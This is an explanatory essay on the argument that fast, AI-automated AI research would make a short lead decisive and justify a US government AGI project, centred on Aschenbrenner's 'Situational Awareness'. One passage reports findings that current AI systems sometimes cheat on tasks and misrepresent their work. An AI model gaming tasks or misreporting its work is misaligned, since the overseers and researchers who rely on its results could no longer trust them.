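# The argument from AI speed to a government AGI project

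## How the argument runs from fast AI progress to a state project

In 2024 and 2025 several writers, and one commission that advises the US Congress, argued that the United States government should run, secure or direct the building of artificial general intelligence. Their main reason was that they expected AI systems to take over the work of AI researchers within a few years, after which research would move too fast for companies or legislatures to keep up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), above all in the chapter *IV. The Project*. Some of his critics doubt the forecast, while others accept it but still reject a state project.

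Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organisation Forethought, sets a much higher bar, reserving the term for systems that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress accelerates, which might lead from AGI to superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and people also call it a singularity or a fast takeoff (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 2025).

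Forecasters measure AI progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer who buys ten times as many chips and finds a method that needs a tenth of the computation has gained two OOMs. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on Aschenbrenner's work, puts five OOMs, a factor of 100,000, between OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and its GPT-4 of 2023. A trained system is a file of numbers, called the model weights, so anyone who copies the file has the system.

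### The five steps

The argument runs like this:

1. AI systems will soon do the work of AI researchers.
2. Their work will compress years of progress into months.
3. At that pace, a lead of months over a rival will become a decisive military advantage: a superiority so great that the rival could not resist, even with nuclear weapons.
4. Companies and ordinary regulation cannot act in so short a time.
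5. The state must therefore take charge.

The claim about automated research requires only AI systems that can do what AI researchers do at a computer: read the literature, think of an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the result. It doesn't require robots or an automated economy. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, also in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines 100 million automated researchers doing this work and concludes that they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

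The military step of the argument is that faster research makes a short lead decisive. If military research runs at ten times its old pace, a country that is one year ahead holds what used to be a ten-year advantage, and a country three years ahead holds a thirty-year one. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to gauge what such a gap is worth. He credits the US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. If that comparison is sound, a lead of two or three years would be enough for a similarly one-sided victory.

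A three-month lead would not be decisive through faster progress alone. At ten times the old pace, it is worth two and a half years of technology, and armies have often coped with gaps of that size. Aschenbrenner's argument that months could be decisive also depends on AI crossing a threshold of ability. He argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and that the side with the superhuman systems might shut down its rival's forces by hacking, even before deploying those systems widely. He qualifies this possibility with "perhaps", and the caution is warranted because it depends on a kind of attack that nobody has yet seen, while the claim about a lead of years is based on a historical comparison.

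On this argument, companies and regulators could not cope with fast AI progress, partly because people do not speed up along with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, imagines the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. (Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course.) Aschenbrenner adds that the AI companies are startups under commercial pressure, and that competition could push them all to race ahead. In *Situational Awareness*, he grants that regulation may suit a world in which AI develops more slowly, but he doubts that evaluations and safety standards, which take years to pass through a bureaucracy, could steer events when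 the situation changes every week.

Fast AI progress is as hard for governments to handle as it is for companies. Presidents also think at human speed, and legislatures meet on a set schedule. The argument for a state project therefore also has to show that a state would do better than companies in the same few months. Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he finds the alternative worse.

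The five steps also depend on the rivals being unable to simply agree to slow down. Aschenbrenner's reason for thinking they can't is breakout, in which one party to an agreement suddenly rushes to acquire the capability that the agreement forbids. If being months behind could mean being behind permanently, each side has a motive to cheat and a reason to fear that the other will. The military step is therefore a reason both to seek the lead and to rule out a treaty that might have made the lead unnecessary.

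### Two claims about speed

The literature contains two forecasts of tenfold acceleration that are easy to confuse. One is that AI will do a decade of AI research in a year. The other is that AI will drive a century of science and weapons development in a decade.

AI research takes place inside data centres. Researchers may have to wait for chips and electricity, but not for cell cultures to grow or missiles to fly. Developing weapons, medicines and materials, by contrast, requires laboratories, factories and physical tests. Aschenbrenner expects explosive progress to begin in AI research and then spread to other fields. He allows that robotics might add a few years of delay, because physical tests are slow and people must build the first robots before robots can build factories.

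The Forethought paper supports the century-in-a-decade claim with a model that includes two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. Under this model, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year, to produce a century of progress. The paper's conservative scenario starts when AI systems collectively match human research effort. Effort then grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten-million-fold in total, which in the model produces more than three hundred years of progress at the present rate.

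So far the model counts only thinking. Experiments, equipment and human drug trials would slow progress, so the paper raises the required growth to 10,000-fold. Growth in its conservative scenario is still a thousand times that requirement, and the paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

The allowance assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for the time experiments take. But if an experiment takes five years however well it is designed, more thinking does not shorten it. The paper replies that abundant thought would lead to far better choices of experiment, and that simulations could replace some experiments. It adds that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could supply the century's worth of progress even if drug trials stood still.

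This seems a fair reply for progress as a whole, but it helps less with the military step. Whatever the average rate of progress, a country needs particular drones, sensors and interceptors to fight, and somebody has to test them and build them in quantity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats that as a separate development, an "industrial explosion" in which robots build the factories that build more robots, and predicts a relatively gradual start. Hacking is the exception, because an attack through computer networks might need little more than fast AI research. That is why so much of the case that a lead of months would be decisive depends on hacking.

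People still make both forecasts. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and greatly speed up research in biology and weapons, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He asked the industry to leave its "default path".

### What "taking charge" can mean

The conclusion that the state must take charge is compatible with many different arrangements. "Nationalization" is the usual word for them, but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cautions that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. The question of state control reached a wider public in early 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over military uses of AI.

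In the lightest form of government involvement, the state buys AI systems and restricts the export of advanced chips, as the United States has done since 2022, while companies decide what to build. A government could go further and require laboratories to vet their staff, protect their model weights against foreign intelligence services, and submit new models for official review before release. Officials could then delay a system, but they would not direct the research.

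Aschenbrenner expects something like a joint venture between cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government. They would work together through defence contracts or a similar arrangement, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He notes that this would give private firms an unusually large role in a technology he compares to weapons of mass destruction. American companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the law does not let them possess an assembled one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the case of greatest government involvement, a laboratory under direct state control, and proposes seven safety features for it.

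Strictly speaking, only the joint venture and the state laboratory are government-led projects. Projects can also differ in which states take part. Forethought compares a project overseen by several governments with a US-only project, regulated private enterprise and a project under the United Nations.

The first four steps don't favor any one of these arrangements, so the choice depends on which danger a person fears. Someone who worries mainly about stolen weights might be satisfied with strict security duties. If the concern is that American laboratories will race each other and neglect safety, merging them looks more attractive, but so does regulating them all at once. Someone who fears a chief executive with military power will want a public chain of command, but has more reason to want several supervised laboratories than a single one.

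### The Manhattan Project as precedent

The standard precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. As Aschenbrenner tells the story, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a bomb was possible, in a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard. The government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but little happened. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, and neither Congress nor the Vice President knew about it. Aschenbrenner does not want an AI project to repeat this secrecy, and suggests that the Senate should confirm its key officials.

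At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product. The New Atlantis takes this figure from Aschenbrenner and converts it to about $100 billion a year in today's economy. The essay compares this with Stargate, a data-centre venture whose private backers promised in 2025 to spend roughly as much each year. No company was going to pay for an atomic bomb in 1941, so the need for public money is a weaker reason for a state project now than it was then, unless the cost rises to the trillion dollars a year that Aschenbrenner foresees.

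The timing is a bigger problem for the argument. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full-scale start of the Manhattan Project. If the decisive period in AI lasts a single year, a similar delay would outlast it. Aschenbrenner answers that the government should begin a couple of years early, which means acting on a forecast, before the evidence he expects to persuade Washington has arrived.

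His chapter also offers a rival precedent, the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project. Boeing, a private company, built it in partnership with the military and later used what it had learned in civilian airliners. The choice of analogy therefore influences which kind of institution seems suitable. That choice remains in dispute, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

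### The main texts and two questions to ask of them

Other texts followed *Situational Awareness* within a year. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a coalition of democracies with a lead in AI. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and the firm Gladstone AI studied how to secure such a project in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which relies on deterrence between states. Besides its paper on the intelligence explosion, Forethought published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which also treats the stakes as high but tentatively argues against centralization.

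| Text | Author | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Dario Amodei | October 2024 |
| Annual report to Congress | US–China Economic and Security Review Commission | November 2024 |
| *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* | Forethought | December 2024 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang | March 2025 |
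| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Forethought | March 2025 |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Gladstone AI | 2025 |

These authors agree far more about the speed of AI progress than about remedies, so it helps to check which institution each text proposes and whether its conclusion would still hold if the compression took ten years instead of one.

The slower case is more plausible than it sounds. Aschenbrenner puts five OOMs of algorithmic progress into a single year. Spread over ten years, that is half an OOM a year, which Situational Awareness estimates human researchers were already achieving in 2024. AI would still pass human level, but there would be time for several elections, new laws and perhaps a treaty. The complaint that regulation is too slow would be much weaker, but espionage would be just as much of a worry, because stealing a copy of the weights would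 take no longer than in the fast case.

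## Aschenbrenner's calculation of ten years of AI research in one

Aschenbrenner reaches the figure of five OOMs in a single year by estimating how many automated researchers the chips of 2027 could run, and then how much they would speed up progress. The arithmetic for the number of researchers is in a footnote to the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and it is easy to check. The estimate of the speedup is mostly judgement, and nearly all of the later dispute is about it.

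### From chips to researchers

The calculation starts from GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems. Aschenbrenner expects fleets equivalent to tens of millions of A100s (an older Nvidia model) by 2027, and he prices an hour on one of them at about $1. To see how much thinking a dollar buys, he uses what OpenAI charged for its GPT-4 Turbo model in 2024, about 3 cents per 1,000 tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and at that price a dollar buys roughly 33,000 of them. With 30 million GPUs, the rest follows:

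- 30 million GPUs × $1 an hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour.
- A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 tokens an hour.
- 1 trillion ÷ 6,000 ≈ 170 million people, thinking day and night.

Aschenbrenner rounds this to 200 million. He then sets half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory in 2024.

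The least certain inputs are the price per token and the speed of human thought. Aschenbrenner assumes that a model as good as a top researcher will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did, because efficiency gains have so far roughly offset the cost of running larger models. In 2024, for example, GPT-4 was cheaper to use than the weaker GPT-3 had been at its release. The figure of 100 tokens a minute for human thought is a rough guess at the pace of internal monologue.

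A newer estimate, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), replaces that guess with a measurement. AI systems used an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a limit of up to eight hours, roughly ten times what Aschenbrenner allows for a working day. The paper also estimates that OpenAI alone can already generate around ten trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, which the paper widens to a range of 2 million to 200 million because the inputs are so uncertain. Aschenbrenner's 100 million is towards the top of that range, but even 2 million would be hundreds of times the research staff of any AI company. Both calculations assume that a system able to do the research will exist and will cost about as much to run as today's models.

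The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Aschenbrenner uses the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's estimate that 125 copies of a model can be exchanged for one copy that thinks 25 times faster. A hundred million researchers at five times human speed would become about a million at a hundred times human speed. The exchange reduces the total amount of thinking by four fifths, but it helps with work in which each step depends on the one before.

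### A millionfold effort for a tenfold gain

When Aschenbrenner wrote, human researchers were improving algorithms by about 0.5 OOM a year, or a factor of three. Ten times that pace is 5 OOMs a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates of the baseline, which range from a factor of 1.5 a year, for the main stage of training in small models, to a factor of ten for the whole process.

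Replacing a few hundred human researchers with a hundred million automated ones, soon thinking at ten times human speed or more, would raise research effort at least a millionfold. Aschenbrenner assumes that this would speed up progress only tenfold, and calls the assumption "conservative if anything". If that gain is spread evenly over the six factors of ten in a million, each tenfold increase in effort speeds up progress by a little under 50 percent.

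So the number of researchers matters less than one might expect. Even with a hundredth as many, progress under the same rule would be more than four times as fast. But nobody has observed a millionfold rise in research effort with a fixed supply of computers. Aschenbrenner bases his figure of ten on less rigorous evidence: some human researchers achieve ten times as much as others with the same equipment, and colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that better planning could save a lot of compute.

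### When the loop sustains itself

The faster pace also has to last for progress to reach five OOMs. Aschenbrenner accepts that AI research has diminishing returns, so whether it lasts depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find.

He answers with a rough estimate from the preceding four years. Algorithms improved by 0.5 OOM a year, becoming about 100 times more efficient, while he reckons the research staff of a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold, from tens of people to hundreds, and by less after adjusting for quality. If AI did the research, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would let a company run 100 times as many automated researchers on the same chips, but the next hundredfold gain would need only ten times as many. Each round would leave more researchers than the next requires, so progress would accelerate.

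Economists have a standard equation for this, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases as A increases only if

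r = λ ÷ β > 1

Progress continues at a steady rate if r is 1 and fades if r is below 1. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Aschenbrenner's account of past research, two orders of magnitude of progress came with a one order of magnitude increase in effort, which implies an r of 2, or higher if effort grew less than tenfold.

The condition depends on AI doing all of the research without being held back by a shortage of compute. It also requires that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the effective number of researchers, that the returns to research stay as they were in the past, and that past progress came from the researchers.

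This last assumption looks doubtful, because the companies were also buying many more chips in those years. Cunningham and colleagues count compute used for experiments as part of research effort. By their figures, staff, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew about threefold a year, which gives a ratio of one instead of two. If better algorithms then only multiplied the number of researchers, the loop would not sustain itself, because compute would not grow with them.

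Chan and colleagues report higher values, using estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The margins of error are wide and extend below 1 in two of the three. With average values from that work, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) had also concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

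Nine doublings are a little under three OOMs. If the series continues, it reaches the full five OOMs only about six weeks later, a result that reflects the choice of equation more than it reflects AI. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, and that the models break down at the extreme, where they yield infinite progress in a finite time.

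Aschenbrenner has a second argument in case r is less than 1. He says the initial jump in research effort is so large that it could produce several OOMs before diminishing returns slow progress. He compares it to a country that raises its spending on science from 1 to 20 percent of GDP. Growth would eventually return to its old rate, but only after decades of much faster progress. He gives a similar answer to people who think automated researchers would only keep progress at its present rate as ideas get harder to find. Sustaining that rate for another four years might take thousands of researchers, he says, and it would be a strange coincidence if 100 million were just enough.

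Algorithmic progress also has a physical limit. Aschenbrenner grants that 25 more OOMs are impossible, since a computer could then train GPT-4 with a handful of calculations. But he sees no reason why five more should be impossible, given how crude present methods are and how much less data a human brain needs. The limit may be much lower for particular kinds of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50 percent efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI research to go through "growth spurts" that end when the easily improved parts are done and the other parts limit overall progress.

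### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a hundred million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important obstacle, and credits the most compelling version of the argument to his friend James Bradbury. Universities have at least tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of compute. If he is right, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little.

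Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are of comparable quality, and that until recently most of them did not work on large language models. Those who do lack access to the know-how companies have accumulated, so they test their ideas against badly tuned baselines. These are good reasons to distrust the comparison, but compute may also be holding the academics back. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI without pulling ahead. Even if true, this would not refute Bradbury's claim that compute is necessary, because it would only show that compute is not sufficient.

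Situational Awareness argues that automated researchers need only use each chip ten times as well as people do. They could spend the equivalent of months checking an experiment before running it. Aschenbrenner's colleagues thought that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would save a factor of three to ten on most projects. Automated researchers might also learn to predict a large experiment's result from the first 1 percent of the run. Much can also be done on a small scale. The original Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed eight GPUs for a few days. Aschenbrenner projects that a company's training cluster could run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year.

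Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether thinking can replace compute in this way. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder, and the loop sustains itself under the same condition as before, r > 1. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort no matter how many researchers are added. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers could set one off without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

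They estimate σ from how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. Their 27 observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measure compute in the ordinary way, the estimate is 2.58, so thinking is a good substitute for compute. When they instead count the near-frontier experiments a company can run, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

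The second way of counting weakens one of Aschenbrenner's replies. He argues that each OOM of training efficiency gives the automated researchers an OOM more effective compute for experiments. That is true for experiments of a fixed size, but the same gain makes the frontier model ten times larger in effective compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments does not change. The dispute is then about how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones. Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation is plausible, since researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but they call the overall evidence on compute mixed.

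Whitfill and Wu's data are too limited to settle the question. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI, in which experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10 percent. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort both estimates, especially the second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their findings as inconclusive.

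A related worry is that some algorithms are useful only at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that the Transformer brings large gains to models trained with a lot of compute and rather small gains to models trained with little. If much of the past decade's algorithmic progress was of this kind, it depended on a growing supply of chips, and estimates of r from that decade are too high for a world in which the supply stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues mention the more hopeful possibility that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were working with ever more compute, and might have found other methods without it.

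Training the final model takes time too. Chan and colleagues put the longest runs at three months or more, so only a few generations would fit in a year. Aschenbrenner suggests doing just one or two big runs, or giving up one of the five orders of magnitude to finish a run in days. He admits that the first option is "kind of scary", because each new model would be a much larger jump from the last.

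Scarce compute also affects his argument about returns. Because chips will be short, he assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort will yield only a tenfold gain. But if the shortage means extra researchers add little in the first round, they will add little in later rounds too, and a value of r estimated from years of rapidly growing compute will be a poor guide to what happens next. His case then depends largely on the initial jump.

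### The tasks that resist automation

The part of a job that people still do limits how much AI can speed it up. If AI does 70 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the job goes about 3.3 times as fast, and making the AI better at its share won't speed it up further. At 90 percent, the limit is ten times. Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning and expects the last tenth of a researcher's job to be especially hard to automate, but he thinks this will delay progress by only a couple of years. He adds that by the time AI can do the last tasks, it will be far better than people at the others.

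The 100 million researchers are of limited help here, because running more copies does not complete a task that AI cannot do at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: the same chips can do more AI research work, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. Since the model treats the tasks as complements, getting more work from each chip cannot fully make up for a failure to automate more tasks. The model omits the shortage of compute for experiments by design, so a favourable result would not answer Bradbury's objection.

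In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an August 2024 essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Trent Kannegieter raised a more basic doubt about whether automated researchers would arrive by 2027 at all. He argued that language models match patterns and cannot reason. GPT-4 rarely got sums with five-digit numbers right, and the best AI score on the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning, was 43 percent, compared with a human average of 84 percent. This evidence is now out of date. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that has since generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop.

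Kannegieter's point about reliability has held up better. A research agent that invents even a small share of its results, and then builds on them, will soon produce nothing useful. Chan and colleagues report that current systems still sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Kannegieter also argued that models would run short of data because experts never write down much of what they know. That seems less of a problem for AI research than for fields like biology, since an AI agent can change a program and quickly learn whether the change worked.

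He also warned that leaders who believed in a three-year deadline could justify almost anything to get there first, including nationalizing the laboratories. He said such measures would be unnecessary if there were another decade.

### The forecast against the evidence of 2026

Aschenbrenner expected AI research to reach the tenfold pace in stages. In 2026/27, AI engineers with some blind spots would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times. In 2027/28, AI would be able to do more than 90 percent of the research, and progress would be at least three times as fast. The tenfold pace would follow in 2028/29. By October 2026, only the first stage was due.

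Most of the evidence on that stage comes from the AI companies themselves. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues have gathered the main figures:

| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI writes | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
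| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from AI among Anthropic's staff | About 4 times | Staff's own estimates, published by Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates, in a survey by METR |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to AI coding inside the company | 100-fold rise in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |

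METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, is the only outside body in the table. Its range of 1.4 to 2 times is close to Aschenbrenner's 1.5 to 2, but it also comes from a survey of what people believe about their own productivity. Such beliefs are weak evidence. When METR tested experienced open-source developers in early 2025, it found that AI made them less productive.

The rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months is the most striking of these figures, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If the share reflects working time, and people did the other 74 percent at their old pace, research would go only about a third faster. Any further speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

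Cunningham and colleagues ask whether gains like these are enough for the loop to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. On past data, raising the score by one point takes roughly 15 percent more effective compute. With their ratio of one between algorithmic progress and research effort, each one-point gain must therefore make research about 15 percent more productive to produce the next.

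To estimate the actual gain, they use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that span, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9 percent, well short of the 15 percent threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of METR's range, would give only about 4 percent per point. Researchers would have had to become about nine times as productive over the whole span to reach the threshold.

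Still, the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may be worth more per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Aschenbrenner's ratio of two would put it below 8 percent, which would mean the loop is already sustaining itself, but his ratio leaves out compute and doesn't properly fit their equation. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence similarly.

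The futurist Ramez Naam sees a much wider gap in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: in OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of the research process, each advance takes more money and compute than the last, and the pace of AI progress shows no sign of increasing.

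A newer METR report on Anthropic, which Noahpinion quotes, contradicts the last of these. METR found that AI progress sped up in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. The report relies on Anthropic's private data and internal index of AI ability, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The choice of index may also explain part of the disagreement with Naam.

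The highest recent figure also traces back to Anthropic. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a post accompanying his video for the campaign group The Midas Project, Leighton Woodhouse writes that the company acknowledged its pace of AI advancement could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. If so, Aschenbrenner's first stage has arrived on time, at or above the upper end of his range, since he forecast faster work and only a gradual acceleration of progress. But the later stages require the feedback loop to get stronger, and progress can continue at twice its old speed for years without accelerating further.

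Forecasters have estimated the likelihood of something close to his second stage. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent, both before the developments of 2026. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

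Better data could narrow these differences, and the companies already hold most of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Even a clearly self-sustaining loop might speed up progress in only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. It might not spread to messier fields, which include much of the work needed to turn a lead in AI into a military advantage.

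## Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Aschenbrenner wants the government to take charge mainly because he expects a lead in AI to produce a lead in weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he applies his Gulf War comparison to a lead of one, two or three years in superintelligence. In the next chapter, he calls for a government effort, The Project, to gain that lead, protect it and control what results from it.

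### Converting a lead into a technology gap

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War as an example of a war decided by technology rather than numbers. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five soldiers for each entrenched defender. Yet the coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner credits guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. These were all products of ordinary engineering, and he concludes that a decisive advantage doesn't require anything "godlike".

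His comparison turns a short lead into a long one by multiplication:

technology gap = lead × compression factor

The compression factor is the number of years of military progress, at the old pace, that fit into one year.

| Lead | Gap at the old pace | Gap at three times the pace | Gap at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
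| 2 years | 2 years | 6 years | 20 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 9 years | 30 years |

Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War, where the gap in military technology was 20 to 30 years. He expects a century of military advances in less than a decade, which is slightly more than ten times the old pace. At ten times the old pace, a country would need a lead of two or three years to match the Gulf War gap, so a one-year lead would fall well short. At three times the old pace, it would need a lead of almost seven years to reach even a 20-year gap.

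The full gap also takes time to open. Suppose two countries have equally good weapons when the first one gets superintelligence. Six months later, at tenfold speed, the leader has made five years of progress and its rival half a year's, so the gap is four and a half years. After two years, when the rival also gets superintelligence, the gap is 18 years. It stays there if both then advance equally fast. For most of those two years, the leader's advantage is much smaller than the coalition's was, and the rival can see it growing.

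### From designs to armies

The coalition won the Gulf War with equipment it had owned for years. The M1 Abrams tank had entered service in 1980 and the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1983. Crews had trained on them, and coalition aircraft had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The gap between the two armies in the field decided the war. Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up research first, so his argument that this would produce a military lead assumes that testing, production and training speed up as much as design does.

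If they don't, the result depends on whether they add a delay or limit the pace. Suppose every weapon takes five years to get from design to the troops, however clever the designers are. A country that reaches superintelligence in 2030 fields its first new weapons in 2035, and a rival two years behind fields its own in 2037. The gap is as large as the multiplication predicts, but it opens five years late. Meanwhile, the rival can steal designs, prepare defences or negotiate.

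A limit on how fast new technology can be deployed weakens the argument more. Suppose test ranges, factories and training schools can absorb only three years' worth of new technology each year. A two-year lead would then put a country six years ahead in deployed technology, even if research ran at a hundred times the old pace. The country could try to skip generations and build only its latest designs, but engineers learn a good deal from building and using the previous generation.

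Military procurement in peacetime is slow. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. War can make procurement much faster. The Manhattan Project produced a usable bomb less than four years after its full-scale start. Aschenbrenner is counting on wartime speed, because he wants the American economy on a wartime footing.

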